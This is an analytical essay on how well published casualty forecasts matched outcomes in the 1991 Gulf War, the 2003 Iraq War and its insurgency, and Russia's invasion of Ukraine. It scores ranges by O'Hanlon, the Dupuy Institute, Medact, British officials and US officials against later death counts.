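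A forecaster who publishes several scenarios can usually find one near the outcome. Dupuy's January ranges together covered every toll from 380 to 630 and from 1,451 to 16,645. To rule out picking the closest scenario afterwards, he would have had to name a main forecast in advance or give each plan a probability. A forecaster who revises an estimate can likewise choose which version to cite later. *U.S. Could Win, But at a Bloody Price, Analyst Says* (Los Angeles Times, September 1990) reported Epstein's warning that the United States and Saudi Arabia could lose five or six armoured divisions. Someone assessing only his December range would miss how far his estimate had moved.

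Readers make a similar selection when they remember only the forecaster who was right. If ten people make independent forecasts, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 65%. Newspapers praised Mearsheimer after the war. He deserves more credit than a lucky guesser because he had explained that the coalition's troops were much better than Iraq's.

Some published forecasts do not belong in a track record because they were made to persuade. Edward Luttwak, a defence analyst, had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. After the war he said he had never intended to give his real forecast, because he was arguing for air power and advocates make forecasts only when doing so helps their case. His published figure therefore doesn't show how accurate his private estimate was.

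## The 2003 Iraq War: ranges for soldiers, civilians and the insurgency

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Baghdad fell in less than three weeks, and the US government announced the end of the war on 1 May. An insurgency against the occupying armies followed, and American forces did not withdraw until December 2011.

Analysts were warier of publishing casualty estimates before the 2003 war than before the 1991 war. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution was an exception. In a January 2003 article excerpted by Brookings, he noted that virtually all the 1991 forecasts had been too high, and he hoped to do better by learning from them. He did this mainly by giving a much wider range, with a low end that allowed for the Iraqi army's collapse.

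O'Hanlon's op-ed, Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, put American military deaths at between roughly 100, if there was little fighting, and 5,000, if there was intense but fairly short fighting in cities. He expected three to four times as many wounded. In a longer memo, Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam*, he based the low end on the Iraqi army collapsing or turning on Saddam, and the high end on the Republican Guard (Saddam's elite troops) fighting as well as its size and weapons allowed. The two ends describe different scenarios, and O'Hanlon gave no probability that the toll would fall between them. He came closest to giving one in his October 2002 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Brookings' *War Against Saddam's Regime*, where he called the lower half of the range "perhaps the most plausible" but saw a "very real possibility" of more than 1,000 American deaths.

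### Scaling up from Panama and Mogadishu

O'Hanlon expected the fighting to take place mainly in cities, so he looked for precedents in urban combat, such as the invasion of Panama in December 1989, rather than in the desert war of 1991. In Panama, about 22,500 American troops overthrew the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, whose defence forces numbered 4,400. The invasion killed 23 Americans, about 125 Panamanian soldiers and perhaps 200 to 600 civilians.

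He then scaled these numbers up to the size of the Iraqi military. The testimony doesn't state his multiplier, but it puts Iraq's forces at about 400,000, including 100,000 elite troops. Dividing by 4,400 gives multipliers of about 91 for the whole army and 23 for the elite troops alone, which closely reproduce his results:

| Deaths | Panama | If the whole Iraqi army fights (× 91) | If only elite troops fight (× 23) |
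|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 23 | 2,100 | 520 |
| Defending soldiers | 125 | 11,400 | 2,800 |
| Civilians | 200–600 | 18,000–55,000 | 4,500–14,000 |

The estimate depends heavily on whether the deaths in Panama are scaled up by the size of the enemy army or of the American force. O'Hanlon assumed an invasion force of 250,000, about 11 times the one in Panama. Multiplying the 23 American deaths there by 11 gives about 250, an eighth of his figure for a war against the whole Iraqi army. His method assumes that each Iraqi soldier would kill as many Americans as each Panamanian soldier had, while scaling by the American force assumes that each American soldier would run the same risk as in Panama, and a single precedent is not enough to determine which assumption is better.

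His second precedent was a raid in Mogadishu, Somalia, in October 1993, in which about 160 Americans took part and 18 died. O'Hanlon thought an initial assault on Baghdad might be 50 to 100 times as large, which at the same death rate means 900 to 1,800 deaths. He presented this estimate as pessimistic, and it is very much so, because it assumes that every part of the assault would go as badly as the worst night of the Somalia mission. In a later Brookings op-ed, *Panama's Combat Lessons Apply to Iraq*, he wrote that better preparation would prevent a repeat of Mogadishu.

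The two precedents give between about 500 and 2,100 American deaths, so O'Hanlon's range extends well beyond them at both ends. His low end seems to assume that the Iraqi military would collapse quickly. In that case, he wrote in the later op-ed, American losses in Baghdad might be no higher than in the 1991 war, when about 150 Americans died in action.

That scenario was close to what happened. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, counted 148 American deaths between 19 March and 1 May 2003. O'Hanlon's range succeeded where most of the 1991 forecasts had failed because of its low end. But it succeeded by a smaller margin than it appears, because he forecast soldiers "killed in action", and 148 appears to include accidents. If accidents caused a third of those deaths, just under 100 soldiers were killed in action.

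### A hit for the wrong reason

O'Hanlon checked his forecast in late October 2003 in further testimony, *A Relatively Promising Counterinsurgency War* (Brookings). American losses were then below 350. He said even another one to two years of deaths at the recent rate would leave the total at the lower end of his range. About 200 Americans had died in the previous five and a half months, so two more years at that rate would have brought the total to roughly 1,200. The actual total passed 1,200 in about one year.

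| Date | American deaths | Distance from the low end to the high end, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2003 | 148 | 10% |
| Late October 2003 | Just under 350 | 32% |
| December 2004 | 1,335 | 66% |
| December 2011 | 4,485 | 97% |

Every total in the table falls between 100 and 5,000, but only the first is a fair test of the forecast, because O'Hanlon was estimating deaths in a war to overthrow Saddam. He thought thousands of Americans might die if elite troops defended Baghdad street by street. Most of the 4,485 died during an occupation that lasted more than eight years, after Saddam's army had ceased to exist. O'Hanlon had testified that a quagmire in Iraq was "extremely unlikely", and according to the memo, the war would not become one "under even the worst of circumstances".

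The final toll therefore fell within O'Hanlon's range largely by coincidence, because his worst case was for a different kind of war. Another 516 deaths would have put the toll outside the range without making his analysis of the invasion any worse. If the range is treated as a 90% interval, its interval score is 4,900 points for either 148 or 4,485 deaths, so the score doesn't show whether a hit was coincidental.

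Whether a forecast deserves credit for a range that contained the actual total depends on how the reader uses it. For a member of Congress who had decided that the war was worth up to 5,000 American lives, the forecast's upper limit held. An analyst who wants to know whether scaling from Panama will work for the next invasion learns almost nothing from the 2011 total, and would do better to score the claims separately. O'Hanlon was right that as few as 100 to 150 Americans might die in the invasion, but wrong to rule out years of fighting.

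O'Hanlon did take the occupation seriously. In his 2002 testimony he warned that ethnic and communal rivalries could erupt into conflict, and that stabilising Iraq might take a decade and require more than 200,000 troops at first. He estimated that this would cost the United States $5 billion to $20 billion a year. But he did not estimate how many American soldiers might die during the occupation, and readers could easily take 5,000 as the upper limit for the invasion and occupation together. He encouraged that reading in October 2003, when he compared his range with a total that included deaths after the invasion.

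### The Dupuy Institute's forecast for the insurgency

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016), in April 2004 the Center for Army Analysis accepted the institute's proposal to prepare an estimate for the Iraq War. The institute delivered a first estimate that December and a final one in January 2005. The institute expected the insurgency to last "around 10 or so years" and to kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans, possibly more, assuming no major new problems in majority-Shia areas.

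The institute had collected data on 28 insurgencies since the Second World War. In each, a developed country had sent troops to a developing one to support or set up a local government, and the fighting had lasted more than a year. The researchers compared the outcomes with ten factors, including population, length of borders, the size of each side's forces and casualty rates. Iraq fell into the worst category on nine of the ten. They judged that the insurgency was regional or factional, and concluded that it would fail if it stayed that way but succeed if it became a national revolt against a foreign power.

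In its account, the institute doesn't explain how it turned these comparisons into a number of deaths, but simply extending the death rate at the time gives nearly the same answer. When the institute made its estimate, 1,335 Americans had died in 21 months, or about 64 a month. At that rate, a ten-year war would kill about 7,600, close to the middle of the institute's range. The database may therefore have contributed mainly the expected length of the war, which was harder to predict in 2004 than the death rate.

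American military deaths fell below the institute's range. When American forces left after 105 months, 4,485 had died, 10% below the low end. Of those, 3,436 died in combat, 31% below the low end. The institute had the duration nearly right, but deaths after its estimate averaged only about 38 a month.

The Dupuy Institute was still much closer than its one known rival. Its president, Christopher Lawrence, recalls in the institute's *Predictions* that the director of another operations research organisation called the estimate too high. The director expected fewer than 2,000 Americans to die and the troops to leave within a couple of years. Since 1,335 had already died, his forecast allowed for at most about 660 more deaths, but another 3,150 Americans died. If we treat both forecasts as 90% intervals and use 1,335 as the director's low end, the interval scores in logarithms are 1.25 for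 the institute and 7.19 for the director. However, Lawrence is the only source for the director's opinion, and he left it out of his book on the forecast.

Lawrence still counts Iraq as one of the institute's three correct forecasts. He calculates that the chance of getting three in a row right would be 12.5% if each were a coin toss and about 4% if each had a one-in-three chance. Both calculations assume that all three forecasts were correct, but the institute's published range for Iraq did not include the actual figure, and neither did the 1991 ranges for a ground war. The Iraq forecast could fairly be called close, but to count it as correct, the institute would have needed to define in advance how close a correct forecast had to be.

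### How Medact added up its range

American deaths are well recorded, but forecasts of Iraqi deaths are much harder to judge. The best-known one came from Medact, a British charity of health professionals, in November 2002, four months before the invasion. *Collateral damage* (Salvage, 2002) estimated that a conventional war would kill between 48,716 and 261,100 people on all sides during the war and the following three months.

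The total adds several separate estimates:

| Component | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle for Baghdad | 4,100 | 105,000 | O'Hanlon's ranges |
| Fighting in four other cities | 2,460 | 63,000 | 60% of the Baghdad figures |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 656 | 33,600 | 10% to 20% of combat deaths |
| Iraqi civilians after the war | 4,000 | 6,000 | UN figures for 1991 |
| Refugees | 15,000 | 30,000 | UN figures for 1991 |
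| Children under five | 23,500 | 23,500 | Half the estimate for January to August 1991 |
| Total | 49,716 | 261,100 | |

The low figures add up to 1,000 more than the total Salvage printed, a trivial slip. Her use of O'Hanlon's ranges is a bigger problem. He had estimated 100 to 5,000 American and 2,000 to 50,000 Iraqi military deaths for the entire war, with civilian deaths in a similar range to those of Iraqi troops. Salvage applied these numbers to Baghdad alone, then added another 60% for Basra, Diyala, Kirkuk and Mosul based on their population. Because she used his ranges, Medact's forecast is also not independent of O'Hanlon's.

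Salvage added up all the low figures and, separately, all the high ones, which makes both ends of the range extreme. Yet Salvage says the report focuses on what is "most likely to happen" instead of giving a range from best to worst case. Even for the low figure, Salvage assumed that someone would use chemical or biological weapons. The high figure includes 50,000 civilian deaths in Baghdad, although Salvage writes in the text that civilian losses there "could reach 10,000".

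More than 85% of the low end, or 42,500 deaths, also comes from after the war rather than from combat. Salvage based this figure on what happened in 1991, when bombing wrecked Iraq's power and water systems and failed uprisings drove about 1.8 million refugees towards the borders. Unless the new war had similar effects, the toll was likely to fall below Medact's range.

Medact also forecast worse outcomes, including up to 200,000 deaths from later ill health. It raised the range to between 375,316 and 3,889,100 deaths if civil war broke out and a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. Nearly all of the increase came from the nuclear attack, for which Salvage adapted a study of a hypothetical strike on Bombay. She allowed only 20,000 deaths for civil war, a figure also taken from 1991. The combined forecast does not apply because nobody used a nuclear weapon.

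*Two new reports conclude that the health costs of war are unaffordable* (Avery, 2003), a news item in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, simplified Medact's forecast by opening with the statement that a war could cause half a million deaths. That is near the highest total Medact considered possible short of nuclear war, about 481,000, which combines its high figure for the conventional war with 20,000 deaths from civil war and 200,000 from later ill health. The item gave the range of 48,000 to 260,000 in the next paragraph.

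### Medact's check of its own forecast

A year later, Medact published a follow-up, *Continuing collateral damage*, in which Farooq, Guitard and colleagues (2003) estimated that 21,700 to 55,000 people had died between 20 March and 20 October 2003. They said the toll was lower than forecast because Iraqi resistance had collapsed faster than anyone foresaw and neither side had used weapons of mass destruction.

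Most of the uncertainty is about how many Iraqi soldiers died. Farooq and colleagues extrapolated from death rates of 3% to 10% in units around Baghdad to estimate 13,500 to 45,000 military deaths, and thought the true number might be near the low end. The Project on Defense Alternatives estimated that major combat up to 20 April killed 11,000 to 15,000 Iraqis, about 30% of them noncombatants, which implies a lower military toll of roughly 8,000 to 11,000. O'Hanlon's range of 2,000 to 50,000 Iraqi troops contains both estimates, but it is wide enough to contain almost any toll between a rapid surrender and the destruction of an eighth of the army.

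The follow-up report compares totals that cover different kinds of deaths. Its new total included only deaths directly caused by violence or military operations, while most of the deaths in the forecast's low end were expected among refugees, children and other civilians after the war. Without those deaths, Medact's forecast is 7,216 to 201,600, which contains the entire follow-up range. The combat forecast was therefore correct, but it was easy to get right because its high end was 28 times its low end.

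The forecast probably missed because of its post-war rows. Farooq and colleagues reported no mass movement of refugees, and said that stockpiling and a short interruption to food aid had prevented shortages, but they had no reliable count of child deaths. If the 23,500 additional child deaths that Medact forecast had occurred, adding them to the follow-up figures would bring the total to between about 45,000 and 78,000, mostly inside the original range. That many child deaths seems unlikely given the better food supply, but nobody could rule it out without mortality data.

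Medact later wrote on its web page for *Collateral Damage* (2002) that many of the report's conclusions and predictions "became reality", without mentioning that its own follow-up had found a lower toll than predicted. Iraq's later civil war makes the claim easier to understand, but Medact's forecast for the first months was too high, and its allowance of 20,000 deaths for a civil war was far too low.

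### When the outcome is itself a range

Researchers have produced very different death tolls for Iraq. *The Violent Death Toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat 2024) compares the main ones. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, records violent civilian deaths from news reports and from morgue, hospital and other records. It may miss deaths that nobody reported. Surveys ask a sample of households who has died and scale the results up to the whole population. They can capture unreported deaths, but a small or unrepresentative sample can produce large errors.

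Studies also differ in which deaths they count. Violent deaths are those from bombings, shootings and other attacks. Excess deaths are all deaths above the number expected at the pre-war death rate, including those from disease and failing hospitals. To estimate excess deaths, researchers need the death rate before and during the war, and errors in either affect the result. A survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 estimated about 405,000 excess deaths up to mid-2011, with a 95% interval from 48,000 to 751,000. Spagat's analysis of the same survey gives about 200,000 violent deaths.

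The table compares these tolls with Medact's range for the war and the following three months. Spagat recalculated the violent-death figures for the two surveys published in *The Lancet*. The Iraq Living Conditions Survey and the Iraq Family Health Survey were large UN-sponsored surveys. The table lists Medact's range as "undecided" where it covers only part of a toll's range.

| Source | Deaths counted | From March 2003 to | Central estimate | Range or 95% interval | Medact's 48,716–261,100 |
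|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project on Defense Alternatives | Violent, Iraqis only | April 2003 | None | 11,000–15,000 | Too high |
| Farooq and colleagues | Violent | October 2003 | None | 21,700–55,000 | Undecided |
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey | War-related | May 2004 | 24,000 | 18,000–29,000 | Too high |
| First *Lancet* survey | Violent | September 2004 | 260,000 | 65,000–640,000 | Undecided |
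| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent | June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 | Hit |
| Second *Lancet* survey | Violent | Mid-2006 | 670,000 | 440,000–940,000 | Too low |
| 2013 survey | Violent | June 2011 | 200,000 | 140,000–270,000 | Undecided, probably a hit |
| 2013 survey | Excess | June 2011 | 405,000 | 48,000–751,000 | Undecided |
| Iraq Body Count, with combatants added | Violent | 2023 | About 300,000 | None | Too low |

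Medact's forecast ran to three months after the war, or about the start of August 2003, so that is the only legitimate end date for judging it. Ending the count in April 2003 would make the forecast look several times too high, while using the Family Health Survey's estimate to June 2006 would make it look correct. None of these studies gives excess deaths for the period Medact specified, but the Living Conditions Survey found only 24,000 war-related deaths over a much longer one. For Medact to be right, tens of thousands more people would have had to die of indirect causes by August. The forecast was therefore most likely too high, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a miss on American deaths.

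A precise score is meaningless when the death toll is disputed. Read as a 90% interval, Medact's range has an interval score in logarithms of 0.73, which is just its width, if 55,000 people died. If 21,700 died, the score is 7.75. Both tolls come from Medact's own follow-up. A scorer could average the score over the possible tolls, but would need to know how likely each one was, and Farooq and colleagues gave no probabilities.

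Some of the disagreement disappears if Spagat is right that the two *Lancet* surveys are unreliable, because the larger surveys and Iraq Body Count agree much better with one another. The first *Lancet* survey covered 983 households in 33 clusters, and Spagat shows that these clusters lay along a few main roads. In the second, 24 deaths in a single cluster fell outside the stated survey period and account for about 50,000 of the estimated deaths. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured the second survey's lead researcher, Gilbert Burnham, for refusing to disclose how it was done. Spagat also cites evidence of fabricated data.

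Spagat has published with Iraq Body Count's founders, so he isn't neutral. A 2021 review of Iraqi health data praised the *Lancet* surveys and dismissed Iraq Body Count. But in 2007 the demographer Beth Daponte had sorted the sources then available into the same reliable and unreliable groups as Spagat, and the problems with the second *Lancet* survey don't depend on his opinion of it.

The range is still wide without the outliers. The Family Health Survey's researchers roughly doubled their raw figure to allow for unreported deaths and for places too dangerous to visit, but Spagat thinks this adjustment was too large. He judges that the extended Iraq Body Count total might be 20% too high or, "at a stretch", half the true number, which implies about 250,000 to 600,000 violent deaths in the 20 years to 2023.

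### What the British government expected

Unlike Medact, whose forecast was too high, British officials forecast too few deaths. The Iraq Inquiry, the official inquiry into Britain's role in the war, reports in *Civilian Casualties* that the Ministry of Defence told military chiefs on 3 February 2003 that an air campaign might kill about 150 civilians. The ministry based this figure on operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999. It had not properly assessed the effects of fighting in Basra, but experience from the Second World War suggested between 200 and 2,000 civilian deaths there.

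The prime minister, Tony Blair, received lower and vaguer estimates than these. The ministry left the numbers out of a letter on 24 February, writing that civilian casualties from anything but the air campaign would probably be "relatively few" unless there was fighting in cities. The next day the head of the armed forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, told Blair to expect civilian casualties in the "low hundreds". Joint intelligence assessments in 2002 had repeatedly warned that civilian casualties could be significant.

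Iraq Body Count later recorded 7,299 civilian deaths up to 30 April 2003, about 24 times Boyce's forecast if "low hundreds" meant 300. The Project on Defense Alternatives' lower estimate, 3,200 to 4,300 noncombatants, is still more than ten times that forecast. The February estimates for bombing and for Basra total 350 to 2,150 deaths, which is also too low, although they did not cover ground fighting in Baghdad. O'Hanlon's much wider range for civilians, roughly 2,000 to 50,000, contains both counts.

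The ministry could be far more specific about a single target. Before an air strike on a house in Basra on 5 April, aimed at the Iraqi general Ali Hasan al-Majid, planners estimated 39 civilian casualties by day or 51 by night, not counting anyone in the target building. The strike went ahead at 5.30 in the morning with smaller bombs than planned. One neighbour reported that it killed ten members of his family, and another that it killed seven children. An initial assessment from aerial images found no damage to surrounding buildings. The estimate cannot be checked properly because it included the wounded, while the neighbours reported only deaths.

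The Inquiry found that the ministry had made only a "broad estimate" of civilian casualties before the war. Afterwards, officials spent more time debating which department was responsible for the issue than trying to establish the number. They mainly wanted to rebut claims that coalition forces had killed many civilians and to maintain public support for the war. The government thus had little incentive to find out how wrong its forecast had been, and volunteers produced the first detailed count of civilian deaths.

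## The war in Ukraine: the February 2022 estimates and the toll since

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three weeks earlier, senior American officials had given Congress separate ranges for how many civilians, Ukrainian soldiers and Russian soldiers such an invasion might kill. The three ranges failed in different ways. The war was still going on in November 2026, so any judgment of the ranges should give the date of the death toll it uses.

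US officials warned members of both houses of Congress on 3 February 2022 that a Russian invasion of Ukraine could kill 25,000 to 50,000 civilians, 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, led the closed briefings, which lasted six hours in total. The New York Times (2022) reported the figures, citing officials in the room who spoke anonymously. In its account, nobody attached a probability to any of the ranges.

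The figures were for an invasion of the whole country, the most aggressive of five options that the officials thought Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had. In that case, they said, Russia could quickly surround or capture Kyiv. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* reported that Milley also gave lawmakers single estimates of 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops killed. The North State Journal reported that Senator Angus King, at a Senate hearing on 10 May, recalled predictions that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks.

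The forecast was conditional on Putin choosing a full invasion, which he did, so it can be judged against what happened. Kyiv did not fall, but that doesn't void the forecast, because the city's quick capture was part of the prediction. Treating the capture as a condition afterwards would repeat Epstein's defence of his 1991 range.

Newspapers differed on whether the civilian range counted only deaths or injuries too. Stars and Stripes (2022) reprinted a Washington Post report that the invasion could leave "up to 50,000 civilians killed or wounded", while The New York Times wrote of deaths. By November 2026 the United Nations had verified 17,968 civilians killed and 57,713 injured, a total of 75,681. The deaths alone are below the range's minimum of 25,000, but the total is well above its maximum of 50,000. The comparisons below use The New York Times's version, which is more detailed.

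### Counting civilians

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) counts a civilian death only after verifying it, so its figure is a minimum. By 27 May 2022, three months into the war, it had verified 4,031 deaths, according to The Kyiv Independent. That is less than a sixth of the forecast's low end. But the office believed the actual figures were considerably higher, because information was slow to arrive from places such as Mariupol, Izium and Popasna (OHCHR, 2022). Ukrainian officials said up to 22,000 people had died in Mariupol alone.

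The forecast could be right at three months only if the UN's count had missed about 21,000 deaths. That is nearly as many as the Ukrainian claim for Mariupol, which was a maximum, so the forecast was probably too high at that date.

By late 2026, the toll is much closer to the estimated range of 25,000 to 50,000 deaths. In *Remarks by Director for Europe and Central Asia Division*, a UN briefing to the Security Council on 9 November, Gotoh (2026) gave the latest verified total, about 18,000, and said the actual figures were likely to be significantly higher. About 7,000 unverified deaths would bring the toll to the low end of the range, and a third of the deaths claimed for Mariupol would be enough to do that. Passing the high end would take about 32,000 unverified deaths.

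Such a gap is plausible because the UN still has little access to occupied territory. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, lists 12 verified deaths in that territory in October 2026, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90. The mission couldn't verify most of those claims, and the Russian authorities have an interest in making them, but the difference suggests how many deaths the UN count may miss.

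The verified count may also reach the range because the war goes on. The mission recorded 2,957 civilian deaths from January to October 2026, up from 2,127 in the same months of 2025. At the 2026 rate, the verified total would pass 25,000 in about two years. A forecast without an end date can therefore be wrong at first and become right later, much as O'Hanlon's range for American deaths came to include the toll of an occupation he had not forecast.

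### Counting soldiers

Neither government publishes a full record of its military dead. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has given inconsistent totals. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) cites his figure of 46,000 killed by February 2025, when American officials estimated Ukraine's losses at 60,000 to 70,000. *Nearly 214,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026) reports that he gave a total of at least 55,000 in February 2026. *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that by 31 July his figure was about 50,000. A cumulative toll cannot fall, so at least one of his totals is wrong or counts something different.

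Independent estimates are much higher. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, put Ukrainian deaths at 125,000 to 150,000 by June 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 248,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026). Fakti's *NYT* (2026) mentions other sources that put the dead and missing above 200,000. Even Zelensky's lowest recent figure is twice the forecast's high end, so the forecast was too low whichever figure is right.

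Russian deaths are better documented, thanks to journalists and hackers. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, and the BBC's Russian service have listed the dead by name, using obituaries, relatives' posts and photographs of graves. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026) gives their total in early November as 285,881. According to UA.News' *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen*, the list leaves out missing soldiers and lags well behind the deaths, because it takes an average of 150 days to recover a body and 236 to register a death.

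In November 2026 hackers gave journalists a copy of the death records held by Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona reduced tens of millions of overlapping entries to 11.7 million separate deaths from all causes since 2021 (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). It checked these against the list of names, the national register of inheritance cases, court rulings and statistics Rosstat had already published. It concluded that the records were genuine and showed at least 490,000 military deaths by the end of September.

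Mediazona and another independent outlet, Meduza, then estimated the deaths that officials had not yet registered, which brought the total to about 700,000. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the method to actuaries and epidemiologists, who use it to account for late insurance claims and case reports. For example, if registrars usually record half of a month's deaths within eight months, then 10,000 registrations by that point imply about 20,000 deaths. The estimate depends on delays following a predictable pattern, but delays in Russia have grown longer every year. Fakti's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026) notes that the margin of error is large and that nearly all of it comes from the last 12 months.

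Independent evidence supports much of the adjustment. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 soldiers reported missing since 2023, and found that fewer than 10% were later confirmed alive. If 90% of the missing are dead and none of those deaths has been registered, they account for 144,000 of the roughly 210,000 added deaths. The other 66,000 or more depend on the statistical model.

Rosstat denied that the hackers behind the leak had obtained its data. Olga Ivshina, a BBC journalist who works on the list of names, found infants and elderly people labelled as servicemen in the database. Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026) puts the joint estimate at more than 720,000 and adds that CNN could not verify it.

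Earlier estimates were much lower. PBS News (2026) reported a CSIS figure of up to 325,000 Russian deaths by December 2025. If that and the new estimate were both right, about 1,370 Russian soldiers would have died each day from January to September 2026. But Ukraine's running tally of Russian losses, which includes the wounded, rose by only about 1,280 a day between late April and late August, so one of the two estimates must be badly wrong. The registered deaths suggest that the CSIS figure is wrong, though the newer estimate may also be too high. Either way, the American forecast of at most 10,000 deaths was far too low, since the list of names alone contains more than 28 times that many.

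### The three ranges at two dates

There was no reliable count of either army's dead after three months. Spreading the latest estimates for Ukraine evenly over the war gives roughly 3,000 to 8,500 deaths by late May 2022. The true figure may well have been higher, because those months included the battles for Kyiv and Mariupol. For Russia, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 25* reported 1,351 deaths after one month according to the Russian General Staff, and 7,000 to 15,000 according to NATO. Tripling these figures to cover three months gives about 4,000 to 45,000.

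| Deaths | Forecast | Late May 2022 | Verdict on the forecast | Autumn 2026 | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 25,000–50,000 | 4,031 verified | Probably too high | 17,968 verified | Undecided |
| Ukrainian troops | 5,000–25,000 | 3,000–8,500, extrapolated | Undecided | 50,000–150,000 | Too low |
| Russian troops | 3,000–10,000 | 4,000–45,000, extrapolated | Undecided | 490,000–720,000 | Too low |

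The forecast also got the ratio of deaths between the armies wrong. Milley's figures implied that nearly four Ukrainian soldiers would be killed for every Russian. If 700,000 Russians have died, the latest estimates imply that between five and 14 Russians have been killed for every Ukrainian.

The ranges have very different interval scores, on which lower is better, when they are treated as 90% intervals and scored in logarithms. The civilian range scored 16.2 on the verified count in May 2022 and 3.2 in November 2026. If the true toll is now above 25,000, it would score 0.3, which is the width of the range. The Ukrainian military range scores between 6.7 and 16.3 on the latest estimates. The Russian range scores 34 on registered deaths alone and 37 on the estimate of 700,000. Its high end was too low by a factor of 49 to 70, a far larger error than any in the forecasts for the Gulf War or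 Iraq.

### Deaths per day and days of war

A death toll is the average number of deaths per day multiplied by the number of days. A forecaster who expects r₀ deaths a day for D₀ days, when the war actually kills r a day for D days, is wrong by a factor of

(r / r₀) × (D / D₀)

Dividing the officials' ranges by the two weeks that King remembered gives a daily rate, which for the Russian army is 214 to 714 deaths. On 8 March 2022, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 Russian troops had died in the first 12 days of the war (Axios, *U.S. estimates 2,000 to 4,000 Russian troops killed in Ukraine war*, 2022). Over 14 days, the same rate gives 2,300 to 4,700 deaths, which overlaps the lower part of the forecast and contains Milley's figure of 4,000.

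This check is weak because it compares one American intelligence estimate with another, and Berrier's agency had "low confidence" in the second. But if his figures were right, the forecast was reasonable for a two-week war. At 167 to 333 deaths a day, the toll would have passed 10,000 after 30 to 60 days, even if the fighting had not intensified.

The table applies the formula to all three ranges. Each expected rate is the logarithmic midpoint of the range divided by 14 days. The actual rates use 700,000 Russian deaths, the middle of the CSIS range for Ukrainian troops, and the verified count of civilian deaths.

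| Deaths | Expected per day | Actual per day | Error in rate | Error in duration | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troops | 391 | 417 | × 1.07 | × 120 | × 128 |
| Ukrainian troops | 799 | 88 | × 0.11 | × 112 | × 12 |
| Civilians | 2,525 | 11 | × 0.004 | × 121 | × 0.5 |

The officials' estimate of how many Russian troops would die each day was almost exactly right on average, so nearly all of the error in the Russian toll came from underestimating the length of the war. They expected about nine times as many Ukrainian soldiers to die each day as actually did, which offset part of the error in duration. They overestimated daily civilian deaths by a factor of more than 200, which nearly cancelled out the error in duration.

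The civilian range therefore rests on the least accurate description of the war, although it looks like the best of the three ranges in 2026. Undercounting doesn't explain the error in that description. Even if all 22,000 deaths claimed for Mariupol were real and missing from the UN's total, civilian deaths would average about 24 a day, roughly a hundredth of the expected rate.

The close match for Russian troops is partly luck, because the daily rate has not been constant. Ukraine's General Staff counted about 870 Russian losses a day, including the wounded, from the start of the invasion to late April 2026, but about 1,800 a day from the end of August to late November. The rate from the first two weeks happens to fit the average over four and a half years, but it would not have predicted the toll in any particular year.

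The two-week duration is also uncertain, since it comes from a senator's memory of a briefing and the officials may have meant their ranges to cover a longer period. If they meant three months, the expected death rate for Russian troops would be only 33 to 111 a day. The forecast would then have been too low on both rate and duration, but duration would still be the larger error, too low by a factor of about 19.

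### Why the officials expected a short war

The South China Morning Post reported that the errors discussed at the May hearing included officials overrating the Russian army's morale, training and sergeants, and underestimating Ukrainians' resolve to defend their country. In 1991, by contrast, analysts had overestimated the defenders' will to fight.

Errors in forecasting the daily rate of losses and the length of the war were linked. An army that fights worse than expected loses more soldiers each day and also takes longer to win, so overestimating Russian competence could lead a forecaster to underestimate both for Russia. Multiplying separate ranges for rate and duration, as if they were independent, would understate the chance of an extreme toll.

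Berrier told the senators that the intelligence agencies had done "a great job". He had a case on whether Russia would invade, since American officials had warned of a full invasion while many of their European counterparts still doubted it. He also said that no assessment had ever concluded that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight, which appeared to contradict his earlier testimony.

Some officials had considered a longer war before the invasion. In the Washington Post's article, a Western security official expected Russia to have trouble holding Ukraine against a strong resistance movement. The New York Times reported that Russian commanders shared this worry. The ranges given to Congress show no sign of accounting for a longer war. American officials quickly revised their view of the war's length once the fighting began. By early April, Fox News reported, Milley was telling Congress that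 it could last "years".

Military aid was also a reason to expect either a very short war or a very long one. In ODNI's *2022 ATA DNI Opening Statement as Delivered to the SASC* (2022), Haines said that Russia had expected a quick victory to prevent the United States and NATO from providing meaningful military aid. The aid would come too late if Kyiv fell within days, but it would help Ukraine keep fighting if the city held. A range of death estimates that assumes Kyiv falls quickly leaves out the deaths from a long war.

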